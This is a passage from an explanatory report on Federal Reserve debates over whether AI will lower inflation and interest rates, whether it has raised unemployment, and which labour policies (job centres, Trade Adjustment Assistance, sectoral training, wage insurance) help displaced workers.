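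### How large is the gain?

Barr cited an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range would match the boost from the internet and related technologies in the late 1990s. He noted that other studies had found much smaller or much larger effects, depending on how fast they assumed AI would improve and spread.

Even 0.9 points would close only half the gap between October's inflation and the Fed's target, and only if spending did not grow faster in response.

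US productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the past three years, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Axios pointed out that the acceleration began before most companies had adopted AI, so it may not support Warsh's case. Barr thinks it is better explained by firms buying labour-saving equipment when workers were scarce after the pandemic, and by many people starting new businesses. He added that AI may only replace the fading benefits of earlier inventions. Productivity would then grow at about its usual rate, and inflation would be no lower than people are used to.

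### When would it arrive?

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, was mainly concerned about timing. In May he said he would not "base monetary policy on the hope that we will have higher productivity growth tomorrow" while inflation was above target. He thought that AI showed great promise but that the Fed could not risk being wrong about AI's effect on inflation.

There are good reasons to expect AI's productivity gains to take time. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them. Barr also cited evidence that manufacturers who adopt new technology often become less productive at first, because they have to retrain people and reorganise. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed told Axios that companies "haven't seen the productivity yet". In a World Economic Forum survey, economists expected most sectors to wait another two years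 for notable gains from AI, longer than they had expected at the start of 2026.

Cook had made this point before Warsh's article appeared. At the Boston Fed in August 2025, she said AI could reduce inflation but the Fed might not be able to rely on that effect within a given period, according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation*.

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, described a situation that would better support Warsh's case. Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026) reported him as saying that a lasting change in productivity is very hard to recognise as it happens, and that people adjust their expectations of growth slowly, so the economy at first behaves as if the gain were temporary. If people don't yet expect to be richer, they don't spend as though they were, and supply can grow faster than demand for a while, which is a good reason to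 cut rates. Basu and colleagues found something similar in older data.

With AI, however, much of the spending has come before the gains. Investors and technology companies expected large gains from the start and began building years before any could show up in the national figures.

### Would a large gain lower interest rates at all?

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, accepted that AI might speed up growth and that inflation might fall, but said interest rates could still end up higher. Permanently faster productivity growth "may increase firms' desire to invest and, hence, their demand for funding", he said on 13 November, as Rugaber reported. Jefferson had been making this case since 6 February, and Barr argued similarly on 17 February. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) noted that this view put the two men at odds with the Trump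 administration and Warsh, its nominee to lead the Fed.

Barr also argued that people who expect large pay rises over their careers have less reason to save today and may borrow more. Less saving and more investment both push the neutral rate up. Barr had already raised his long-run estimate of it modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity, and he concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

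Textbook growth models express the link between growth and interest rates in one line:

r* = ρ + σg

Here r* is the neutral rate after inflation, g is the long-run growth of income per person, ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending even over time. If σ is 1 and AI permanently adds 0.9 points to g, the neutral rate rises by 0.9 points; if AI adds 0.3 points, the rate rises by 0.3. The formula is a rough guide at best, because other things, such as an ageing population, also move the neutral rate.

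Cook suggests that the neutral rate could fall once the productivity gains from AI arrive. That is compatible with Jefferson's argument, which is about growth that stays higher, if AI raises productivity only once. The investment boom would then end, and growth would return to its old pace.

Evidence of a large, early productivity gain would answer Musalem's objection but strengthen Jefferson's argument. Suppose AI raises productivity enough that inflation returns to 2 percent and people expect it to stay there. If the neutral rate settles at 2 percent after inflation, the neutral policy rate would be 4 percent, slightly above today's rate. The Fed would then have no room to cut, even though Warsh would have been right about inflation.

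### How Warsh's position changed

As chairman, Warsh is still optimistic about AI but no longer uses it to argue for low rates now. He announced five task forces after his first meeting in June, including one on productivity and jobs, according to Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). FedScoop reported that he told House members in the summer that AI would probably make the country "richer" and "more productive", and would bring more work and higher wages if it followed the pattern of earlier technologies.

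At Jackson Hole in late August, he turned his earlier claims into questions. He asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He also asked whether future AI models would need even more capital or would help to find "a capital-light solution". The second question matters a great deal for the neutral rate because much of the present pressure on it comes from the cost of building AI. If the next models run on a tenth of the hardware, investment could fall even as productivity rises, which would make his original conclusion much more plausible.

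Warsh said the task forces' recommendations would "have no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture". According to Irwin, the members of the productivity and jobs group are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with the AI company Anthropic. All three have ties to companies that build or fund AI, so they may be inclined to expect large gains. But a forecast of large gains would not by itself be an argument for lower rates, as Jefferson's reasoning shows.

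At the task force's conference on 16 November, Warsh said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned of job losses and an AI bust. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for part of its recent rise. Jefferson expects higher interest rates if growth stays faster, as Warsh forecasts.

### Inflation and interest rates in 2026

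In her July speech, Cook said inflation had fallen to 2.3 percent in April 2025, before changes to tariffs. A year later it was an estimated 3.8 percent, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Fed uses for its target. Cook blamed most of the latest rise on gasoline, which had become more expensive because of the conflict in Iran. Without food and energy, inflation was still 3.3 percent, the highest since 2023.

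Inflation eased for a time, as Cook had expected in May. The latest figure was 3.7 percent when Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole, but he was not reassured. More than half of the 199 kinds of goods and services in the index had risen in price by over 3 percent in a year, compared with about a third in the two decades before the pandemic. He said the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices".

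In September the FOMC voted unanimously to raise the policy rate by a quarter of a point to support what it called a "timelier" return of inflation to 2 percent, Saphir reported. August inflation was 3.4 percent. The committee left rates unchanged in October, but inflation that month was back at 3.8 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fed expected to raise rates as inflation bites*. In mid-November Jefferson said the direction of inflation should count for more in future decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026). Markets now expect another rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. An economist at the accounting firm KPMG thought a quarter-point rise most likely and a half-point rise possible.

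It is hard to say how much of this inflation is due to AI. Higher energy prices and tariffs have also contributed, and none of these officials has estimated AI's share. The inflation figures do not prove Warsh wrong about the long run, since he might say that inflation would have been even higher without AI. But so far they provide little support for his case.

### Expensive chips and expensive electricians

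Cook returned to the subject at Oakland Tech Week on 28 September. She expected productivity gains to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", but not in time to offset the inflationary pressure later that year. She said AI appeared, for now, to be adding to inflation and delaying its return to target.

Cook did not think the Fed should respond to every price that AI pushed up. If computer chips become scarce, their price rises, which encourages manufacturers to make more, and the price should ease as they do. Raising interest rates would do little to speed this up and would mainly hurt people outside the chip industry, such as builders and car dealers. That is why she called the Fed's tools too blunt for narrow sectors and said that "addressing relative price shifts is not our role".

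She was more worried about costs that spread. Data centres use construction workers, electricity and other things the whole economy needs. If a data-centre developer hires an electrician away from a house builder, the next house costs more. If the power grid cannot keep up, a bakery pays more to run its ovens. In May she had said that electricity and water prices had each risen by about 5 percent in a year. *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) reported a similar warning from Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, about AI price spikes spilling over into unrelated parts of the economy.

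The distinction is hard to apply. Smartphones have become more expensive because AI companies want the same components, and it isn't obvious whether that is a narrow price shift or a spillover. Cook's view of the neutral rate is also a reason not to lower rates. If AI investment has made total spending too high, the Fed should raise rates even though the spending is concentrated in one sector. Much of the resulting reduction in spending will be in other sectors, such as housing, which leaves more resources for building data centres.

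Three days later, in a conversation with Williams, Cook named AI's effect on inflation as one of her main concerns for 2027. "I worry about when the productivity gains that would produce disinflation will come," she said. She also worried about where the next shortages would be.

### Little room even for cyclical unemployment

High inflation limits the Fed's response to AI layoffs even if Cook's critics are right and the unemployment is cyclical. The Taylor rule, the formula for setting interest rates that Orphanides tested on the 1970s, gives an idea of how much. One version is

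policy rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) − (u − u*)

with the same symbols as in the earlier formulas. Suppose AI layoffs push unemployment to 5.5 percent while the natural rate stays at 4.2 percent, so that all of the extra unemployment is slack. The rule then gives these policy rates, to compare with the current 3.9 percent:

| | Inflation at 2 percent | Inflation at 3.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rate of 1 percent after inflation | 1.7 percent | 4.4 percent |
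| Neutral rate of 2 percent after inflation | 2.7 percent | 5.4 percent |

With inflation on target, the Fed could cut rates by more than two percentage points if the neutral rate is 1 percent, and by more than one point if it is 2 percent. With inflation at 3.8 percent, the rule implies a rate increase in both cases, even though 1.3 percent of the labour force is out of work only because spending is weak.

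The rule is too strict in that it treats all inflation alike, when some of the current inflation comes from energy prices that may soon fall. If the Fed judged that underlying inflation was 3 percent, the rule would allow a cut of about 0.7 points with the lower neutral rate, but none with the higher one. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that economists don't know enough to rely on a simple rule like this. The FOMC's rate is also already well below the rule's, which would be 5.7 percent with no slack, inflation at 3.8 percent and the lower neutral rate. If AI layoffs began this winter, the committee might first cancel the rate rises it is now considering, and cut only later.

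Slack would bring inflation down, but slowly. Under the Phillips curve used earlier, with backward-looking expectations, 1.3 points of slack lower inflation by about 0.4 points a year. Inflation would therefore take more than four years to fall from 3.8 to 2 percent, and many of the people laid off would wait a long time for help from the Fed.

Officials also worry that a cut could hurt the Fed's credibility. In February Cook said that after nearly five years of inflation above target it was "essential that we maintain our credibility", according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook calls recent inflation numbers 'disappointing'*. In July she told the Exchequer Club in Washington that "the risks from high inflation concern me more at this time". If the Fed cut rates with inflation near 4 percent, expected inflation could rise. The inflation-adjusted policy rate would then fall further than the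 Fed intended, and the Fed might soon have to reverse the cut.

Unlike in 2010, the Fed could cut interest rates a long way if inflation were low enough. It would be most likely to get that chance in an AI bust, because the neutral rate would fall and some of the pressure on prices would ease.

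## Has AI raised unemployment so far?

If AI has raised unemployment, the effect is too small to see in the national figures. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, below the 4.3 percent Cook cited in February. There is better evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. But even if AI is the reason, those who weren't hired aren't necessarily unemployed, and rate cuts might still help the ones who are.

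### The national figures

| | When Cook spoke | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3 percent (January) | 4.0 percent (November) |
| Participation rate | About 62.1 percent (January) | 61.8 percent (November) |
| Vacancies as a share of all jobs, filled or not | 4.0 percent (December 2025) | 4.6 percent (October) |
| Vacancies per unemployed person | Slightly less than 1 | About 1.1 (October) |

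Unemployment was last this low in January 2025, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The same release showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. A few years ago that would have suggested a recession. But with little immigration, few extra people need work each month, so the number of new jobs that keeps unemployment steady may now be close to zero, according to Lichtenberg's *'Welcome to the new zero'* (2026). Employers still added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the latest three months.

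Unemployment fell partly because some people stopped looking for work, which Cook had warned about. Labor force participation fell by half a percentage point between January and August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It has since recovered slightly, to 61.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). If participation had stayed at its January level and all the additional people in the labor force were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 4.5 percent.

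That is an upper limit, because many of these people have retired. Among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are retired, 80.7 percent had jobs in November, about the same share as just before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counted 441,000 people in August who wanted a job but had stopped looking because they thought there were none for them, a number that had changed little. If AI had driven large numbers of people out of the labour force, both figures should be worse.

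Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year. Most of this drop is probably an artefact. The economist Guy Berger explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January without revising the older figures. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000.

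Layoffs were still rare in October, when employers laid off about 1 percent of their workers, close to the lowest rate on record, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). But employers also hired few people, and 28 percent of the unemployed in November had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the largest share since December 2021. Berger reads this large share as a good sign because the number of people out of work for less than 15 weeks has fallen, so those out of work for longer make up a larger share of a smaller total. However, the number in that longer-term group has hardly changed in a year, so they have benefited little from the recovery.

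### Coders

Cook's first early sign was weaker demand for coders. Vacancies for US software developers on the jobs site Indeed more than doubled in the hiring boom after the first year of the pandemic. By mid-2025 they were about a third below their early-2020 level. Most of the fall came before the end of 2023, when AI could do far less of a coder's work than it can now. The Fed's interest rate rises from March 2022 and overhiring by technology firms probably explain most of that early fall.

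They explain less well why young developers did so much worse than older ones. In the August 2025 version of a study of payroll records, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had kept growing.

Demand for office workers may now be recovering. In October vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which include many software firms. Irwin points out that both are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. Vacancies in the rest of the economy fell, since the national increase was only 214,000. But one month's vacancy figures are unreliable, and the hiring rate did not change. AI may also have made the figures harder to interpret, because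 software that writes job advertisements makes it easier for firms to post jobs they have no definite plan to fill.

### Recent graduates

The New York Fed's unemployment rate for college graduates aged 22 to 27 reached 5.8 percent in early 2025, its highest since 2021, while the rate for all workers was about 4 percent. New graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. They lost that advantage before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

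A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt graduates more than other people, with or without AI. Suppose a company has 100 employees and normally hires ten people a year to replace those who leave. If it stops hiring, its employees keep their jobs, but ten applicants have to look elsewhere, and many of them are likely to be just out of college. The US labour market has been in a similar state for some time. Rainey reported that Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "low hire, low fire" after the November figures.

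This explanation fits Fairlie and Wu's finding that new graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to other groups. A hiring slowdown that hurt the other groups just as much would not show up in their comparison, but neither would the effect of AI if it had also reduced hiring for those groups.

### Payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the same Stanford study. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divides them into five groups, and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

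They see no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

The study's headline figure of 19 percent combines these two changes. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. There are 89, which is 19 percent fewer than 110. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off a fifth of those they had. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

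High interest rates could also explain the gap, since they affect some occupations more than others. But the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't limited to coders. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid to their own work. It's hard to see why interest rates or remote work would produce that pattern.

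Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still don't claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. Their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, and estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on technical choices.

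The education result is difficult to interpret. If demand for graduates has fallen for other reasons, the result counts against AI as the cause. But AI is particularly good at the sort of knowledge colleges teach, so comparing only workers with similar education may remove part of AI's effect.

Payroll records also can't show what happened to the people firms didn't hire. If three million young people would otherwise have held exposed jobs, a 19 percent reduction would mean 570,000 fewer jobs. If none of those 570,000 people found other work, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.3 percentage points higher. If three quarters of them took other jobs or stayed in education, it would be less than 0.1 points higher.

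Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether this had happened to them since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 percent said yes, while 6 percent had got a job that didn't exist before AI. Layoffs ran at about 1 percent of jobs a month, or roughly 40 per 100 jobs over the same period, so AI would account for less than a tenth of them. But workers don't always know why they lost a job, and the question misses anyone who wasn't hired because of AI.

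### Firms that use AI

Other researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses an official Danish survey to identify firms that first adopted AI in 2023, and monthly wage records to track their employment. Because firms that adopt AI are larger and employ different kinds of workers, the paper compares each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11 percent further behind its trend than employment at other firms had.

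The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25 percent below trend. They hired fewer people but did not lay off more, which matches the American payroll records.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, because it shows which firms were using AI. But firms choose whether to adopt it, and a small firm that expects poor sales might both stop hiring and try AI to save money. It would then look as though AI had reduced its staff. Employment at the adopters was 7 percent below trend even in occupations with little exposure to AI, which may be a sign of such trouble. Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on total Danish employment, and attributed only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to firms' adoption of AI.

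*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied US firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand fell for occupations whose tasks AI could do, but that the net effect on employment was small. Workers with only a few such tasks moved their effort to their other tasks, and firms that became more productive employed more people overall. But nearly all of the period came before generative AI, which can do a much wider range of tasks, so workers may now have fewer other tasks to move to.

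Of the studies discussed here, Kaymak's comes closest to showing that AI has affected unemployment itself, since it linked exposure to AI with longer job searches. Fairlie and Wu's result for graduates is the best evidence against such an effect.

### Why fast progress in AI may not show up yet

Most American firms still don't use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services. The Bureau later asked about any business function, and the share was 17 percent in December 2025, according to Barr. Part of that increase is due to the broader question. A year later the share was about a quarter, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

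Large firms are more likely to use AI. About 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees used it at the end of 2025, and 88 percent did in a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms. But most of the users in that survey were still experimenting or running pilots, and a model that can do most of an accountant's tasks has no effect on employment while a firm is still testing it. Cook said in May that many businesses had not yet used AI to change how they organise work, and that the vast majority of small firms in a Fed survey reported no change in their labour costs.

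When firms do need fewer people, they can often cut staff without layoffs. About 2 percent of American workers quit their jobs each month, so a firm could typically shrink its workforce by 2 percent in about a month by not replacing those who quit.

The national effect could be hard to notice even then. Suppose firms that use AI employ half of all workers and reduce their staff by 2 percent over two years. That would remove 1 percent of the country's jobs. Employers fill about 3.4 percent of all jobs every month, so they hire that many people in about nine days. Most of the people affected would probably find other work, and unemployment would rise by much less than 1 percentage point.

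The AI boom also creates jobs. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, and builders added 8,000. Work for electricians at data centres could keep unemployment low even while junior analysts are looking for jobs. If data-centre construction stopped, the analysts' unemployment would be easier to see in the national figures.

### How Fed officials read the evidence

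Christopher Waller said in February that fears of mass job loss were overstated, and the evidence so far supports him. He was responding to an extreme scenario from Citrini Research, so Cook could still be right about smaller job losses.

Cook has become more cautious about the evidence. In February she pointed to coders and graduates as signs that the transition had begun. In May she said there was no "conclusive evidence" yet that AI was destroying jobs before it created new ones, though this "may still be on the horizon". In September she said there was limited evidence of widespread disruption in the labour market, according to Irwin, and paid more attention to AI's effect on prices. None of this contradicts her February argument, which was about what might happen. But the gap for young workers had widened over the previous year, so her September comments fit the national figures better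 than they fit the payroll records.

### Is any of it structural?

To support Cook's argument, evidence must show both that AI displaces workers and that they then stay unemployed even when spending is strong. For example, AI might keep a graduate from getting a junior coding job. If she takes a job at an insurance company instead, she isn't unemployed, though she may earn less. If she spends a year looking because software firms want only experienced engineers, her unemployment is structural. If she can't find work because the insurance company has too few customers to hire her, her unemployment is cyclical, and a rate cut could help. The ADP records would show the same missing coding job in all three cases.

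Vacancies give little sign of a growing mismatch between workers and jobs, which should shift the Beveridge curve outward, with more vacancies at any given unemployment rate. In October 2026 the vacancy rate was 4.6 percent and unemployment was 4.1 percent. The vacancy rate was last higher in May 2024, when unemployment was 4.0 percent, so the relation between the two has barely changed in almost two and a half years. These totals could still hide a mismatch that affected only a few occupations.

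Wages also don't suggest that the natural rate of unemployment has risen. If it had, employers should be competing harder for workers, but hourly pay grew by only 3 percent in the year to November, which Long said was the slowest pace in more than five years. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics nevertheless thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with few idle people available to hire. He may be right, since pay grew at an annual rate of about 3.7 percent over the latest three months, according to Berger. But low immigration could cause a shortage of workers even without AI.

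Pay in the occupations that AI affects doesn't settle the question either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted employment rather than base pay. Cook's argument relies on firms competing for scarce workers. There is some sign of this competition in construction, but not in the base pay of workers whose jobs AI complements. Firms may be rewarding those workers with bonuses or shares, which the study's measure of pay excludes.

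The best evidence for Cook's view may be that the gap for young workers widened after the rate cuts of late 2025, from 15 percent before the cuts to 19 percent by June 2026. If high interest rates had been the main reason firms weren't hiring young people for these jobs, one might expect the cuts to have narrowed the gap. But this is a weak test, because rate cuts work slowly and the gap might have widened even faster without them. Cuts could also lower young people's unemployment by creating other jobs for them, without narrowing the gap.

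The hiring slowdown could also cause a mismatch between workers' skills and jobs later. Experienced coders and analysts have kept their jobs partly because they know things that people learn only at work. If firms train few beginners now, they may be short of experienced staff in ten years, and people who never got a first job won't be qualified to fill the vacancies.

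## Which other policies were proposed, and do they work?

Cook spent one sentence on education, workforce and other nonmonetary policy, which she thought might work better than rate cuts because it can be targeted. "Workforce" policy could mean anything from apprenticeships to job centres, though PYMNTS, in *Fed’s Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit*, took it to mean training. The United States has tried many such policies since the 1960s. Wage insurance and personal help with job searches have done well in careful studies, while the results for training range from no gain to a large one. But wage insurance and the best training schemes have reached few people.

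Barr gave a longer list a week before Cook spoke: creating jobs, training workers and connecting them to new jobs. He thought that in a jobless boom, society would also have to rethink the safety net so that the gains did not all go to a small group of capital owners and "AI superstars". In the Reuters report of the Bostic interview, jobless benefits and retraining were the reporter's examples, not quotes from Bostic.

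Barr also said that the record of helping workers through such transitions was "not encouraging". His footnote cites Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025), a paper for the Jackson Hole conference. Katz's slides from the conference cover two centuries of education and wages and don't evaluate programmes for displaced workers, but they are relevant to education, which Cook named first. According to the slides, a rising reward for education explained about 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. Sending more people to college was therefore a better answer to earlier technologies than it may be to AI, which can do much of what graduates do. Education is also a slow remedy, because a child who starts school next year won't look for a job until the 2040s.

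### What each measure would do

A policy lowers the natural rate if it helps more unemployed people find work each month without extra spending. The table applies this test to an unemployed coder in the imaginary town that is short of electricians.

| Measure | How it might help the coder | Effect on the natural rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches her to wire houses | Lowers it, if electricians are still scarce when she finishes |
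| Placement | Finds her a hospital that needs someone to run its software | Lowers it, because she fills a vacancy sooner |
| Wage insurance | Tops up her pay if her new job pays less than the old one | Lowers it, because she will consider more vacancies |
| Jobless benefits | Cover her rent while she looks | None, or a small rise if she looks for longer |
| Public jobs | Employ her directly | Lowers it only if private employers would not have hired her |

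Unemployment benefits don't reduce unemployment, but they may still be the most valuable of these policies to a worker who loses her job to AI, because they prevent hardship even when nobody can find her another one.

### Job centres

The best test of ordinary American job centres began in 2011. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 funded two national programmes, one for adults and one for people who had lost their jobs. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* evaluated them in 28 randomly chosen areas. The researchers randomly assigned most eligible job seekers to one of three groups. The first could use only the basic services open to everyone, the second could also get help from staff, and the third could get all of this and public money for training.

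Access to staff help raised job seekers' earnings. In surveys, people who had it reported earning about $7,100 (20 percent) more over 30 months than people with only the basic services. Administrative records, which leave out some kinds of jobs, show a smaller gain of $3,300 (7 percent) over 36 months. On average, the group with access to staff help received only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance than the basic group, though they also attended more workshops and took more skills assessments. The benefits exceeded the costs for both job seekers and taxpayers.

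Offering training had no measurable additional effect. A typical trainee enrolled about three months after joining the study, finished about five months later, and earned less in the meantime. Only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

But this was a weak test of training, because many people without WIA funding paid for courses themselves or found other funding. Half of the group with WIA funding enrolled in training, compared with 41 percent of the group that had only staff help. If training raised each extra trainee's earnings by $5,000, the average difference between the groups would be only $450, which is easy to miss when people earn tens of thousands of dollars over the period. Mathematica Policy Research called the evidence on training inconclusive.

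The results may not carry over to people displaced by AI. About 77 percent of the participants had no more than a high-school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. Unemployment was also about 8 percent in 2012. When vacancies are scarce, a person who finds a job sooner may have got it ahead of someone else, and this would still appear as a gain in a trial that compares individuals. In Cook's scenario, employers have vacancies they can't fill, so participants who found work would be less likely to take jobs from other job seekers.

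### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help people who lost their jobs because of imports. It offered income support, free training and help with the cost of moving. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, argues that TAA failed mainly because it reached too few of these workers. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and in more than six years officials approved none of the 26 applications.

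Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and approvals reached nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration was much stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15 percent. The most workers approved in any year since then was about 280,000, in 2010. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people approved before then.

Workers who did get help seem to have benefited. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared similar groups of laid-off workers whose applications went, almost at random, to stricter or more lenient government investigators. The study followed about 300,000 workers over 20 years of the programme. Those who took up TAA gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but after ten years their total earnings were about $50,000 higher than those of similar workers who did not retrain. In the areas with the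 most unemployment, TAA also reduced mismatch by making people about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry.

By the tenth year, TAA workers no longer earned more per year than the others, and Hyman thinks this is because their new skills had gone out of date. That is a bad sign for retraining in response to AI, which may change what employers want faster than earlier technologies did. Hyman estimated the programme's return at between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, which ranges from breaking even to a good investment.

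In an earlier evaluation, researchers at Mathematica found that TAA had little effect, but they studied people laid off just before the Great Recession. The comparison group could look for work before the economy collapsed, while many TAA workers were still in training then. Even good training would have helped these workers little, because few employers were hiring when they finished.

A similar programme for AI would have even more trouble deciding who qualifies. When a factory moves to Mexico, the cause of the layoffs is fairly clear. So far, AI seems to have affected employment mainly by reducing hiring, and a graduate cannot prove that a firm would have hired her if it had not bought software. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would avoid this problem by strengthening support for people who lose a job for any reason. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor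 Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring a scheme specifically for automation that could grow with the number of jobs lost. That scheme would still need a way to decide who qualifies.

### Training for particular industries

The strongest results for training come from programmes that prepare people for jobs in a specific industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers. The programmes screen applicants, teach them an occupation and general workplace skills, and provide other support. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent, and the gains persisted.

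Katz and his colleagues looked most closely at WorkAdvance, a programme whose participants earned more because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. This is roughly the remedy Cook's argument implies, since the programme moves workers from where they are plentiful to where employers will pay more for them. But the trial enrolled only 2,564 people, through four providers, and the research organisation MDRC noted that earlier reports had found gains for only some of the providers' programmes in some years.

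Raising a low-wage worker's pay is easier than replacing a professional salary. Someone who earns $25,000 can gain 28 percent by moving to a job that pays $32,000. A coder who earned $120,000 would probably take a large pay cut even after an excellent course. The programmes also screen applicants, so they may work less well for people who would not pass the screening.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance is for people who have to accept lower pay. Under TAA, laid-off workers aged 50 or over could skip the training and instead receive up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. For example, a machinist who went from a $50,000 job to a $42,000 one would receive up to $4,000 a year.

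In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before, using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefit rules also change at 50, so they estimated that effect using workers whose TAA applications had been unsuccessful, then removed it.

Access to wage insurance made people 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, because workers without access had caught up. Across the four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 (about a quarter) more than workers just too young to qualify, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner. The programme more than paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on jobless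 benefits.

Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that the subsidy pushed people into lower-paid jobs. It also didn't make them more likely to change industry, which is a drawback if the aim is to move coders out of coding. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of data from Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance looks like the better choice for many older workers because it gets them back to work sooner.

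The details of such schemes matter a lot. A Canadian scheme paid 75 percent of the difference but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and it had only modest effects. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks.

Wage insurance would also do little for two groups that AI may affect most. Recent graduates who have never had a job have no previous wage to insure, so a subsidy for employers who hire beginners would suit them better. Well-paid professionals would soon reach the limit on payments, which was $10,000 in the 2009 version of the programme, according to Leibenluft. The product manager in Citrini Research's scenario, whose pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000, would lose more than $10,000 in the first month.

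### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills on AI job losses in 2026. Many would set up training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). That priority is odd, because the evidence is stronger for staff help and wage insurance than for ordinary training.

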